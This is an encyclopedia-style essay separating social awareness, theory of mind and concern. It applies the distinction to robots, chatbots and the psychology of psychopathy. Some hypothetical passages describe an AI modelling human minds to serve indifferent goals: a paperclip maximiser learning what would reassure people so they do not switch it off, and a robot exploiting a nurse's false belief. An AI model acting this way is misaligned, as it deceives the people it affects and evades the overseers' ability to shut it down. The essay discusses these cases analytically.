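# Social Awareness and Indifference in Artificial Agents

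## What social awareness, theory of mind and indifference mean

Social awareness, in the narrow sense, is sensitivity to the presence of other agents and to what goes on in their minds. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it, such as a person, a chimpanzee, a delivery robot or a chatbot that can operate a web browser. Psychologists developed most of the vocabulary by studying people and apes, and engineers have since borrowed it for machines.

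A delivery robot in a hospital corridor and a swindler can both do harm. The robot's software sorts whatever its camera picks up into floor and obstacle, and a nurse counts as an obstacle, as a trolley does. The robot plans a path past where she is standing and runs into her when she steps back. The swindler sells worthless bonds to pensioners. He can tell which of them are lonely, what each one wants to hear and roughly when they will start to doubt him, and it does not bother him that they will lose their savings.

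The robot and the swindler have very little in common, though both might be called socially unaware. The robot fails to perceive agents, meaning that it does not distinguish people from the other things in the corridor. The swindler perceives people well and is good at modelling their minds, that is, at working out what they believe, want and feel. He lacks concern, which is the weight that an agent's own goals give to how others fare. He has plenty of what psychologists call social cognition, the processes by which an agent detects, interprets, predicts and responds to others.

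The three capacities do not form a hierarchy with concern at the top, because someone can care about another person while having a poor model of their mind. For example, an aunt may love her nephew but every year buy him a present he would have liked when he was six.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The usual name for the ability to model minds, "theory of mind", comes from a paper about a chimpanzee. Premack and Woodruff (1978) defined it as crediting oneself and others with mental states, such as purposes, beliefs and doubts. They called this a theory because we cannot observe mental states directly but can predict behaviour by assuming them. In an everyday example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone watches a woman search through her purse and thinks that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she believes it is in there.

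Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had taken part in cognitive tests for ten years. They showed her thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach. They then paused the tape and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. The trainer left the room while she chose so that he could not give the answer away. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came from a single problem, in which the man had to lift cement blocks out of the way. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that she credited the man with a purpose and with knowledge of how to achieve it. They conceded that the experiment could not rule out that Sarah had met similar situations in her own life and chose the picture that completed a familiar sequence.

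Three philosophers who replied to the paper, Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, saw a further difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) describes. If an ape and its rival both know where the food is, the ape can predict the rival's next move from its own knowledge, without considering what the rival knows. A convincing test needs a case in which the two minds differ. Knowledge is a bad candidate because nobody can know something untrue, and rivals often want the same thing. Beliefs can be false, so Dennett suggested letting chimpanzees watch an experimenter leave the key to a banana locker in box A, and then watch a character called Sneaky Pete move it to box B. A chimpanzee that attributes beliefs should expect the returning experimenter to go to box A. The difficulty was finding a way for the chimpanzee to show what it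 expected.

Children can simply answer a question. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested children aged three to nine with stories of this shape, and their abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an online catalogue entry, gives the structure: a character puts an object in location x, and while he is away someone transfers it to location y. In the best-known version the character is a boy called Maxi and the object is his chocolate. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues simplified the task in 1985 so that they could give it to autistic children, and it is their version, the Sally-Anne task, that Bloom and German (2000) describe as the standard one. It goes like this:

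1. Sally puts a piece of chocolate (in many tellings, a marble) in her basket.
2. Sally leaves the room.
3. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box.
4. Sally comes back and wants her chocolate.
5. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it.

The right answer is the basket. Sally did not see the chocolate being moved, so she still believes it is where she left it and will act on that belief. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the chocolate actually is. Most children answer correctly from about the age of four (Perner and Roessler, 2012, *From infants’ to children's appreciation of belief*).

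Any test like this, in which someone has to say what a person with a mistaken belief will think or do, is a false-belief task. The logic is easier to see if we compare the story with a version in which Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the chocolate.

| How the child arrives at an answer | Sally is away during the move | Sally watches the move |
|---|---|---|
| From where the chocolate is now | box | box |
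| From where Sally first put it | basket | basket |
| From what Sally believes | basket | box |

The right answers are "basket" when Sally is away and "box" when she watches. A child who answers from the facts fails the standard story, in which Sally is away. But a child who always names the first hiding place passes it without considering what Sally believes. That child fails the story in which Sally watches, so only a child who answers from Sally's belief gets both right.

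A wrong answer can also have more than one explanation. Bloom and German point out that, besides understanding false beliefs, the child has to follow two characters through a story, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the chocolate was and where it is now. A child who understands that beliefs can be false might still fail because they lost track of the story.

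The Sally-Anne story also tests only one part of the ability, understanding that someone can be wrong about a fact. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a widely used set of tests for preschoolers covers this and four other things: two people can want different things, two people can hold different beliefs about the same situation, someone can be ignorant of a fact, and someone can feel one emotion and display another.

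Researchers have never used these terms consistently. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) tried to get a panel of specialists to agree on a lexicon, but no term's definition was accepted by everyone. They recommend "mentalizing" for the general ability to attribute mental states, a definition that 90 per cent of the panel accepted. They recommend keeping "theory of mind" for one way of doing so, reasoning from folk knowledge about how minds work. There is a good case for the change, but work on machines has mostly kept the older usage, in which theory of mind is the general ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and predict behaviour from them.

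### Empathy and concern

An agent can work out what someone wants without wanting him to get it. Premack and Woodruff therefore could not tell whether Sarah, when she chose the photograph of a solution, was indicating what the man would do, what he should do, or what she would like to happen to him. To find out, they filmed the banana problems again with a second man. The first, Keith, was her favourite trainer, and the second, whom they call Bill, was an acquaintance for whom she showed no affection. For each problem Sarah could now choose between a good outcome and a bad one. Most of the bad outcomes were mishaps, such as the man falling over the box or lying on the floor with cement blocks strewn over him.

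She chose the good outcome for Keith eight times out of eight, but for Bill only two times out of eight. She may have just liked some of the pictures, so Premack and Woodruff ran a further test with Bill's tapes. This time she could choose a good outcome, a mishap that fitted the problem on the tape, or an equally attractive picture of an unrelated mishap. She picked a mishap ten times out of twelve, and nine of the ten fitted the problem.

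Premack and Woodruff were careful in interpreting this result. Sarah may have thought Bill was clumsy, though they found that unlikely, and favouring a picture of an accident is far from wanting to cause one. The result also comes from only one chimpanzee's responses to two men. But if their preferred reading is right, Sarah understood the same problem in the same way for both men, while feeling goodwill towards one and something closer to ill will towards the other.

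The word "empathy" tends to blur this difference because it covers both understanding and feeling. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels, and affective empathy is being moved by it. *The Dual Facets of Emotion Perception in Adult Attachment Representations*, a review of research on empathy and attachment, defines affective empathy more fully as resonating with another's emotional state while remaining aware of whose state it is. Quesque and colleagues would reserve "empathy" for the affective kind and drop the term "cognitive empathy", since on their definitions it is just mentalizing. The older pair of terms is still widely used, and it is useful for describing the swindler, who has a great deal of cognitive empathy but no affective empathy.

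Affective empathy is easily mistaken for concern. A train passenger who finds a baby's crying unbearable may comfort the baby, or may move to another carriage. Psychologists call the passenger's own upset personal distress, and they distinguish it from empathic concern, which is directed at the other person. In *Self-oriented affective empathy is associated with increased negative affect*, a study of two large samples of the general population, people prone to personal distress reported worse well-being, while empathic concern had no association with anxiety or depression. The primatologist Frans de Waal, whose scheme is summarised in *Empathy During Crises*, holds that sympathetic concern need not involve sharing the other's emotion. A nurse or doctor, for example, may be concerned for a patient without feeling the patient's distress.

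Researchers disagree about whether concern is part of affective empathy. The review of attachment research treats it that way, while *The development of cognitive and affective empathy from ages 3 to 20* lists it as a third component of empathy, a drive to act for others' benefit. Listing it separately is much more useful for machines, because one can then ask whether a robot's choices take account of people's welfare without first settling whether the robot feels anything.

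### Two meanings of "social awareness"

Ordinary definitions of social awareness often include both understanding and concern. Many American schools use the definition from CASEL, an organisation that promotes the teaching of social and emotional skills. CASEL's *What Is SEL?* defines social awareness as the ability to understand the perspectives of others and empathise with them, including the capacity to feel compassion. Its examples include taking others' perspectives, recognising what a situation demands, and "showing concern for the feelings of others". The California Department of Education's *T-SEL Competencies* uses nearly the same wording. Including concern is sensible in a goal for schools, since teachers don't want students to use their understanding of others to cheat them.

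Clinicians use "social awareness" much more narrowly. Parents rate a child's behaviour on the Social Responsiveness Scale, a questionnaire used to screen for autism. One of its five subscales is called Social Awareness. Channell, Phillips and colleagues (2015) report in *Patterns of autism spectrum symptomatology in individuals with Down syndrome* that the scale's makers define this as the "ability to pick up on social cues". A separate subscale, Social Cognition, covers interpreting those cues. Neither definition includes compassion. One of the Social Awareness items is "Seems to react to people as if they were objects", which also describes the hospital robot's fault.

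The abilities can be related in people even though separate subscales measure them. Among the 46 young people with Down syndrome whom Channell and colleagues studied, scores on Social Awareness and Social Cognition correlated at 0.62. A child who misses cues also tends to misread them. There is less reason to expect the abilities to occur together in machines, because engineers can build a person-detector and leave out everything else.

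The robot is deficient in social awareness under both definitions, while the swindler is deficient under CASEL's but may not be under the clinical one. So an engineer who is told only that a machine is "socially unaware" can't know whether to replace the camera or rewrite the goals. The narrow sense, which leaves out concern, is the better default, with a warning wherever someone means the wider one.

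### Objectives, reinforcement learning and language models

Concern in a machine needs a definition that does not rest on feeling, and the idea of an objective supplies one. An objective is the utility or reward function by which an agent ranks outcomes, or by which its developers train it. Take the simplest case, with two parties. Let S be what the swindler gains from a deal and V what the victim gains, and suppose that he ranks deals by

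U = S + w × V.

The number w measures his concern for the victim. If w is zero, he is indifferent, meaning that with his own gain held fixed, his ranking of outcomes does not depend on how the victim fares. A negative w would be ill will rather than indifference.

Suppose a sale brings him 10 and costs the pensioner 50, while making no sale leaves both at zero. The sale is worth 10 to him if w is zero and 10 − 5 = 5 if w is 0.1, so he goes ahead in both cases. He leaves the pensioner alone only when w rises above 0.2. Making the sale therefore shows that his concern is small, but not that he has none. A cleaner test would offer him two ways of earning the same 10, one that ruins the pensioner and one that does not, because an indifferent agent has no preference between them.

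An indifferent agent can still attend closely to someone else. The swindler keeps the pensioner cheerful until the cheque clears, because she might ring her bank if she became worried. Her mood matters to him only through its effect on S, which is why the definition holds his own gain fixed.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, to increase the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. If the hospital robot earns 1 point per delivery and loses 0.01 for every second on the way, its reward contains nothing about nurses. It may still learn to avoid them because collisions waste time, but it will avoid trolleys for the same reason. Its developers could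 subtract 5 points for hitting a person. The objective would then give people's welfare some weight, but a robot that cannot distinguish people from trolleys in its camera images might still run into people who step back. You can't tell from a collision alone whether the fault lies in perception or in the objective.

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. In the first stage of training, the objective is to predict text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11. No term in that penalty measures whether anybody is better off. Predicting text still involves minds, because people write about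 people. For example, keeping track of what Sally saw helps to predict the next word after "Sally came back and looked for her chocolate in the".

Developers usually train the model further, often by reinforcement learning with rewards based on people's ratings of its answers. This brings human preferences into the objective, though a highly rated answer does not always benefit the person who rated it. Developers can also connect the model to software that carries out its instructions, such as sending emails or running code, which makes it an agent in the ordinary sense. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system believes or cares about anything. Indifference as defined above requires only a ranking of outcomes, but even that is hard to identify in a language model, because the ranking implied by its choices in use may differ from both the text-prediction penalty and the later reward.

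## Whether "socially unaware" is a coherent description of a machine

Nobody calls a paving stone socially unaware for failing to notice the people who walk on it. If the hospital robot differs from the stone only in being more complicated, the description may not apply to the robot either, or perhaps to any machine.

### The category-mistake objection

Some sentences seem to apply a description to the wrong kind of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* gives "The number two is blue" as a standard example, and the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who coined the term "category mistake", used "Saturday is in bed". These sentences are odd in a way that a plain falsehood such as "2 + 2 = 5" is not, and "The number two isn't blue" is just as odd. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, report that many philosophers regard treating any artifact as an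 agent as a category mistake. If those philosophers are right, a machine can be neither socially aware nor socially unaware.

The prefix "un-" raises a further difficulty, which Aristotle's discussion of blindness in *The Categories* illustrates. He treats blindness as a privation, the absence of something that a thing ought by nature to have. Similarly, we call a creature toothless only if it lacks teeth at a time when it should have them, so a species that never has teeth is not toothless. Aristotle contrasts privation with ordinary denial. Either "Socrates is ill" or "Socrates is not ill" must be true, but "Socrates has sight" and "Socrates is blind" can both be false, for instance before he reaches the stage at which sight is natural.

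Calling a robot "socially unaware" implies that it should have social awareness, whereas calling it "not socially aware" means only that it lacks such awareness, as a paving stone does. A critic can accept the second description and reject the first, because a machine has no nature that would make awareness normal for it.

This objection is better than the charge of a category mistake. "The paving stone isn't aware of the people walking on it" is pointless to say but sounds true, so it seems we can say that an object lacks awareness without sounding odd. People can also extend a description to new kinds of thing. On one account that the encyclopedia discusses, anyone who calls something green takes for granted that it has a colour, and "The number two is green" is odd because everybody knows that numbers have no colour. The philosopher Ofra Magidor points out that a mathematician can announce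 that polynomials, like numbers, are either prime or composite, and then call a particular polynomial prime without sounding odd. An engineer could likewise say that robots in busy corridors either take account of people or fail to, and then call one of them unaware. We would understand the engineer, but we might still ask why the robot ought to take account of anyone.

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle also allows looser kinds of privation. We can say a plant is deprived of eyes because some things naturally have eyes, even though plants do not. A mole is deprived of sight compared with animals in general, and a blind man is deprived of it compared with his own nature. Any robot without social awareness is socially unaware in the plant's sense, but so is a paving stone, so a useful complaint needs a stricter standard.

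### A standard taken from the machine's job

Machines do not have natures in Aristotle's sense, but their jobs can determine which abilities they should have. The hospital robot cannot safely share corridors with people who step backwards without looking unless it distinguishes them from trolleys. It should have this ability in the same sense that a knife should be sharp. A pocket calculator has no such job, so it isn't unaware of anybody. Aristotle adds that blindness is relative to a particular organ, object and set of circumstances, which also makes sense for machines. It is a fault in the robot if it misses a nurse in plain view of its camera, but not if it misses one behind a closed door.

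Calling a machine "socially unaware" is a claim about how well it fits its surroundings. A robot that is faultless in a warehouse where nobody works at night might therefore become socially unaware on the day a hospital buys it, although nothing inside it has changed. In the same way, a pair of shoes can become too small when it gets a new owner. Anyone who uses the description ought to say which job they have in mind. That is harder with a general-purpose chatbot, because it does many jobs. A user's grief matters a great deal when the chatbot is drafting a letter of condolence, but hardly at all when it is converting miles to kilometres.

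In *What does it take to be a social agent?* (2020), Fernández Castro, Hakli and Clodic propose minimum requirements for social robots in general. The robot must identify other agents and vary its behaviour in their presence. It must also tend to seek interaction and show some interest in what others do, because they think that proper sociality takes more than an ability to manipulate people. It is sensible to require a delivery robot to identify people. Seeking them out might be right for a companion robot, but a delivery robot that sought out nurses to talk to would be worse at its job.

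### The intentional stance

A critic could grant all this and say that a robot that does its job well merely has good sensors, and is no more aware of people than a smoke alarm is of fire. Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) offers a reply based on three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature, as when we predict that a branch will break under snow. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

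Dennett's main example is a chess computer so complicated that even its designers cannot predict its moves from its program. An opponent's best hope of predicting them is to ask which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals and information. Dennett notes that this works whatever the computer is made of and whether or not it is conscious.

Dennett (1981) makes the stronger claim in *True Believers* that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. He considers the objection that this would make the lectern in his lecture room a believer. We could predict that the lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. But we already knew that it would stay put, so attributing beliefs to it gives us no new power to predict.

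A second objection is that belief would then depend on the observer, since an intelligent enough Martian could predict human beings from physics alone. Dennett replies that the Martian would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker who orders 500 shares in General Motors could have done so with countless different finger movements and sounds, and the market would have responded in the same way, but the Martian calculates only the movements that actually occur.

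The intentional stance covers ignorance as well as knowledge. When someone does something unexpected, we usually suppose that they didn't hear or see something before we doubt that they are rational. "The robot hasn't noticed the nurse" is this kind of explanation, and we can use it to correctly predict a collision. But if the robot's software classifies everything as either floor or obstacle, anyone who knows this can make the same prediction from the design stance. Calling that robot unaware is little more than a convenient shorthand.

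Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests when such a description would be more than shorthand. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. But in every such case, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A simple thermostat lacks this variety, since one mechanism explains every time it turns on the boiler.

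People tend to adopt the intentional stance whether or not it is warranted. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, thinks it harmless to say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, because nobody takes this seriously. With language models, he warns, it becomes harder to tell shorthand from literal belief. Symons and Abumusab expect companies to build chatbots that exploit human social psychology, which would make gut reactions a poor guide to what the chatbots can do. A test that doesn't rely on our impressions would therefore be useful.

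### The functional test of awareness

A functional definition identifies a capacity by what it does. The corresponding test for awareness of other minds is to change what another agent believes while holding the physical facts fixed, and see whether the system's action changes appropriately.

Suppose a hospital robot can speak and helps nurses find supplies. Somebody has moved the insulin from the top shelf of the fridge to the bottom one, and a nurse is now walking towards the fridge. She may have watched the move or been out of the room when it happened, but the insulin is on the bottom shelf either way. A robot that keeps track of what she believes will tell her about the move only if she missed it. A robot that always announces the location, or never does, is not responding to her belief.

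In symbols, let a(w, b) be the action the system takes when the facts are w and the other agent believes b. The system is insensitive to the difference between two beliefs, b₁ and b₂, if

a(w, b₁) = a(w, b₂).

This counts against it only when the two beliefs call for different actions. If the nurse is going to lunch, the robot has no reason to mention insulin, whatever she believes.

The tester cannot change the nurse's belief and keep every physical fact the same, because a nurse with a different belief presumably has a different brain state, and in this story she also has a different past. The tester instead holds fixed everything else that bears on the right action. Dennett describes pivot points in social life, where what people do depends on whether they hold a particular belief and not on the many other ways they may differ. The tester is looking for a system whose own behaviour depends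 on what someone else believes.

A robot could pass the insulin test by following a simple rule, such as speaking up whenever the nurse had been out of the room. To rule this out, the tester can vary how the nurse learns about the move, for example by having her read a note on the fridge, hear about it from a colleague or see it through a window. If the robot stays silent in all these cases but speaks when the note is out of date, her belief explains its behaviour and no single cue does. Bennett makes the same point about the animal and its food.

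Appropriate behavior depends on the system's goals. A robot built to steal insulin would keep quiet when the nurse had missed the move, because her mistake serves its goal. It would pass the test just as a helpful robot would, since the test measures awareness, not kindness. An indifferent robot might do nothing in either version because the nurse's wasted time does not affect its reward. To find out whether such a robot can model her belief, the tester needs a case where the robot's reward depends on what she believes, such as one where it cannot leave until she hands over the insulin.

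One failure doesn't prove that a capacity is missing. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of language models that miscount the letter r in "strawberry". The models receive the word as a few chunks rather than separate letters, so the error is closer to poor eyesight than to an inability to count. But consistent success across different tests still matters. The paper also describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but is at chance on everyone else's, which suggests that he has memorised the answers.

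The same method can test perception by replacing the nurse with a trolley of the same size and speed and checking whether the robot behaves differently. The swindler's choice between two equally profitable deals tests concern in the same way.

### Indifference as an attitude and as a ranking

In its everyday sense, "indifferent" sounds like a character flaw. A man who sees a stranger fall on the ice and walks past is indifferent in this sense. We blame him because he noticed her and could have cared, but didn't. Indifference of this kind is an attitude that requires awareness.

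In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, indifference is only a matter of ranking, as it was for the swindler when w was zero. With S now standing for whatever the agent is after and V for the welfare of others in general, the condition is

U(S, V₁) = U(S, V₂) for every S, V₁ and V₂.

A machine that has never detected a human being can satisfy this definition, because the definition requires neither coldness nor knowledge that other people exist. Such a machine could not, however, be indifferent in the way that the man on the icy street is.

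Because V makes no difference in the formula, any gain in S, however small, outweighs any harm to others. If the hospital robot is rewarded only for fast deliveries, it will choose a route that involves knocking a nurse over if that route is one second faster overall, even though it has no wish to hurt her.

### Which combinations of awareness and concern are likely to last

An agent can be aware of others, concerned for them, both, or neither. An agent that both models others and cares about them has good reason to stay as it is, because understanding people helps it do them good. Such an agent still makes mistakes, but its concern gives it a reason to correct them.

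Concern without awareness is less likely to last. Suppose the robot loses points for hitting people but cannot yet tell them from trolleys. If it can learn, the penalty gives it an incentive to find out which shapes in its camera images are people. The combination lasts only where something prevents learning. The aunt, for example, doesn't learn that her nephew doesn't want her presents because he thanks her warmly for them every year.

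A system may also lack both social awareness and concern for others, and it can stay that way if other agents don't affect its task, as with a thermostat. If they do, a capable learner benefits from modeling them even if it is indifferent to them. A delivery robot, for example, loses less time if it can predict when nurses will step back. Learning to predict this makes the robot more socially aware without changing its objective.

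The fourth combination is awareness with indifference, as in a swindler. It seems stable because an accurate model of other people helps an agent pursue almost any goal they can advance or obstruct, and ordinary learning doesn't add new terms to the agent's objective. The main reason to doubt this is the claim that fully understanding others' suffering would itself produce concern.

### The three capacities in six cases

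The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of the paperclip maximiser, an extremely capable machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The table compares it with a stone and four familiar machines.

| | Distinguishes agents from objects? | Models what they believe or want? | Gives weight to their welfare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | No | No | No, and it ranks nothing |
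| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| Ordinary chess program | Assumes an opponent without detecting one | Only by assuming that every opponent plays to win | No |
| Obstacle-avoiding robot | No | No | Only if its reward includes a term for people |
| Paperclip maximiser | Yes | Yes, where this helps to make paperclips | No |
| Chatbot | Often, from text | Disputed | Hard to establish |

The stone has no ranking of outcomes, so it isn't indifferent even in the decision-theoretic sense. A thermostat can count as ranking temperatures, if we are generous. Dennett is willing to grant it half a dozen beliefs, but he points out that the same device could control the water level in a tank, so there is little reason to say that its beliefs are about heat. He then imagines adding an eye that can distinguish shivering occupants and an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is. This thermostat would have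 begun to perceive people, though perhaps only as a way of measuring the temperature.

A typical chess program searches possible moves assuming that its opponent will choose the best reply, so in a given position it plays the same way against a grandmaster and a child. Dennett's chess computer might have information about its opponent, such as that he cannot see four moves ahead and has a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. A program that used this information to set traps would pass a narrow version of the functional test, because its move would depend on what the opponent could foresee.

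The obstacle-avoiding robot is the machine that most clearly deserves to be called socially unaware. Fernández Castro and colleagues describe a different robot, which walks around two people who are talking even though it has plenty of room to pass between them. They think we may call it a social robot if a rule about not disturbing conversations keeps helping us predict what it does. They leave open whether its sociality resembles ours.

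The paperclip maximiser is not socially unaware in the narrow sense. If people might switch it off, it has a reason to find out what they know and what would reassure them. Improving its perception or its model of human minds would help it achieve its goal, but would not protect people whose homes stood on iron ore it could use.

The chatbot is the hardest case, partly because it is easy to confuse a language model with the system built around it. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and he calls confusing the two a "profound category mistake". He sees no such mistake in asking whether the whole system has beliefs, but his answer for a simple question-answering chatbot is no, and he adds that it does not even know that a person is asking. He made that judgement in 2022,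 and it applies less clearly to a chatbot that runs searches, checks the results and keeps notes about its user. A footnote in Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) mentions the cautious alternative of describing the chatbot as playing a role. A chatbot that seems to notice a user's distress would then be playing a character who notices it.

In *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, AbuMusab argues that a chatbot that can hold a conversation is a social agent, whatever it believes. Conversation often involves working out what someone means but doesn't say. If a woman is asked whether she is coming to a party and answers that she has to babysit, she means no. In a 2023 study that AbuMusab cites, GPT-4 interpreted such remarks correctly 84 per cent of the time, close to the lowest human figure of 86 per cent. This is some evidence that GPT-4 is sensitive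 to other people's intentions, though a model that had read enough similar exchanges might do well without considering the speaker.

Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that language models cannot have a theory of mind, because a theory of mind is a causal theory and language models cannot learn causal relations. We can use the functional test to challenge this argument. If a chatbot's actions suited people's beliefs across many unfamiliar situations, either it would have learned how beliefs cause actions or it would have managed without a causal theory. In both cases it would be aware of others' beliefs in the functional sense.

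### Whether awareness requires conscious experience

Everyday uses of "aware" can count against a functional definition. A driver lost in thought on a familiar road may slow down for a cyclist, leave her plenty of room and later insist that he wasn't aware of her. If he is right, he responded well but had no conscious experience of her, and a machine that has no experience is aware of nobody, however well it responds. AbuMusab reports that Kenneth Himma goes further and considers consciousness necessary for any kind of agency.

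The driver may have been conscious of the cyclist and immediately forgotten her. But even if awareness does require experience, "socially unaware" would apply either to every unconscious machine, excellent or dangerous, or to none of them, because on Aristotle's account an unconscious thing was never supposed to have experiences. Either way, the phrase would not help engineers decide which robot to repair. They would need a description such as "fails to keep track of what people believe", which the functional test would still measure.

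Grzankowski and colleagues recommend treating beliefs and desires separately from consciousness. They think ordinary practice gives us some basis, open to correction, for attributing undemanding states such as beliefs and desires to chatbots, but that attributing consciousness calls for much more caution. Social awareness in the narrow sense can be classed with the undemanding states, so it is reasonable to call a machine aware of a nurse's mistake without implying that the machine is conscious, as long as the reader knows that "aware" has this narrow sense.

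### Whether full understanding of suffering must lead to concern

According to another opposing view, the swindler doesn't understand his victims as well as he appears to. Fully grasping what it is like for a pensioner to lose her savings includes grasping that it is terrible, and anyone who grasped that would want to prevent it. On this view, someone who says "I know exactly what she is going through, so what?" doesn't know. He has learned facts about her suffering, as a person blind from birth might learn facts about red.

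This view is somewhat plausible, because people often become kinder when another person's situation becomes vivid to them, and much cruelty depends on not thinking about the victim. If the view is right, no agent can be fully aware of others and still indifferent to them, so an indifferent machine is socially unaware even in the narrow sense.

The claim that anyone who fully understands suffering will be moved by it depends on what "fully" means. If being moved is part of full understanding, the claim is true by definition. A swindler who is unmoved by his victims' suffering then understands it incompletely, but still well enough to defraud them. If full understanding means having an accurate and detailed model of what the other person feels, the claim could be false, and cases such as psychopathy are relevant to it. The way people treat themselves already gives some reason to doubt it. Someone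 who nursed a parent through lung cancer may know very well what the disease is like and still smoke.

Being moved may also not be enough, since a swindler who feels a little concern for the pensioner can still go ahead with the sale. Anyone defending the claim would have to show that understanding produces enough concern to change what an agent does.

A paperclip maximiser needs only as much understanding of people as its goal rewards. It has to predict what people will do when they are frightened. If a deeper kind of understanding would make it care about their fear, its objective gives it no reason to acquire that understanding.

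## Human evidence that understanding people and caring about them can separate

Psychologists have tested many real people who resemble the invented swindler. Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes callousness, manipulation, shallow emotions and poor self-control. Clinicians diagnose it with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, scoring a person on twenty traits after reviewing their life history. If some of these people understand others well but care little about them, understanding does not guarantee concern, at least in humans.

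### What psychopathic offenders understand about other people

Nearly any adult would pass the Sally-Anne task, so Blair and colleagues (1996), in *Theory of Mind in the Psychopath*, used a harder test, the psychologist Francesca Happé's Strange Stories. In each story, someone says something that isn't literally true, such as a white lie, a joke or a bluff, and the participant has to explain why. Blair's team gave the test to 25 psychopathic prisoners and 25 other prisoners and found no difference between the groups. The psychopathic prisoners also did better than the most able autistic adults Happé had tested.

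Psychopathic participants in *Theory of mind and psychopathy* also showed no general impairment in identifying mental states from photographs of people's eyes. Blair drew a strong conclusion from such results, writing in 2006 that there were "no indications of Theory of Mind impairment in psychopathy" (quoted in Sharp and Vanwoerden, 2014).

Blair's study of 50 prisoners was too small to rule out that psychopathic prisoners are slightly worse than others at understanding people. With 25 people in each group, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. Blair's team would probably have missed a slight difference.

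### Taking a perspective on request and automatically

Someone who can explain a white lie when a psychologist asks about it may still not think about other people's minds when nobody asks. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers investigated this with 106 men in a high-security prison in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (2018). They used a computer task that Dana Samson and colleagues introduced in 2010. Each picture shows a room with dots on its walls and a human figure facing one wall. The instructions give the participant a number and tell him whether to judge his own view or the figure's. He then says whether that view contains that many dots.

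Suppose there are two dots, one of them behind the figure. A participant who has to report what the figure sees must ignore the second dot, which he can see himself. The slowing this causes is called egocentric interference. When he has to report what he sees himself, the figure is irrelevant, but most people still answer more slowly if the figure sees a different number. This is altercentric interference, and a simple measure of it is

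A = T(views differ) − T(views agree),

where T is the average time a participant takes to report his own view. A positive A suggests that he has worked out what the figure sees even though nobody asked him to.

Men with higher scores on Hare's checklist showed less altercentric interference but about the same egocentric interference as everyone else. They could therefore take the figure's perspective on request but seemed less inclined to take it automatically. *Thinking about Others' Minds* reports that Drayton and colleagues suggested this may let psychopathic people avoid dwelling on the emotional consequences of what they do to others.

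This would cause callous behaviour in a different way from the swindler's formula. There, w was zero, so he considered the pensioner's loss but gave it no weight. A man who thinks about his victim only when it is useful may never consider her loss when deciding, and would then act as if w were zero, whatever its real value.

However, the dot task may not measure mind-reading, because a figure facing a wall could simply draw attention to that wall. In 2014 Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow, which cannot see, and found similar interference. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* raises further doubt, based on research with newly sighted children, schoolchildren and adults. If the slowing comes from attention, the psychopathic prisoners may have been better at ignoring something irrelevant. The distinction between requested and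 automatic perspective-taking is worth keeping, but the evidence that psychopathy affects only the automatic kind is still weak.

### How complete the separation is

*Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) combined 477 records covering 142,692 people, making small differences easier to detect. The figures below are differences from comparison groups in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean less empathy.

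| | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring higher in psychopathy | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Antisocial groups | −0.43 | −0.11 |

Antisocial people in general had more trouble understanding others, while psychopathic people had more trouble sharing their feelings. But psychopathic people were also slightly worse than the comparison group at understanding others, by 0.22 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the psychopathic group does better than about 41 per cent of the comparison group. A single study would need about 325 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small.

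*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) covers only studies that used tasks to test how well people understand others. Across 42 studies and 7,463 participants, people with more psychopathic traits did worse on tasks about both thoughts and emotions. The link was stronger for callousness and manipulativeness than for impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour. This fits poorly with Blair's view, which implies that callous, manipulative people read others well.

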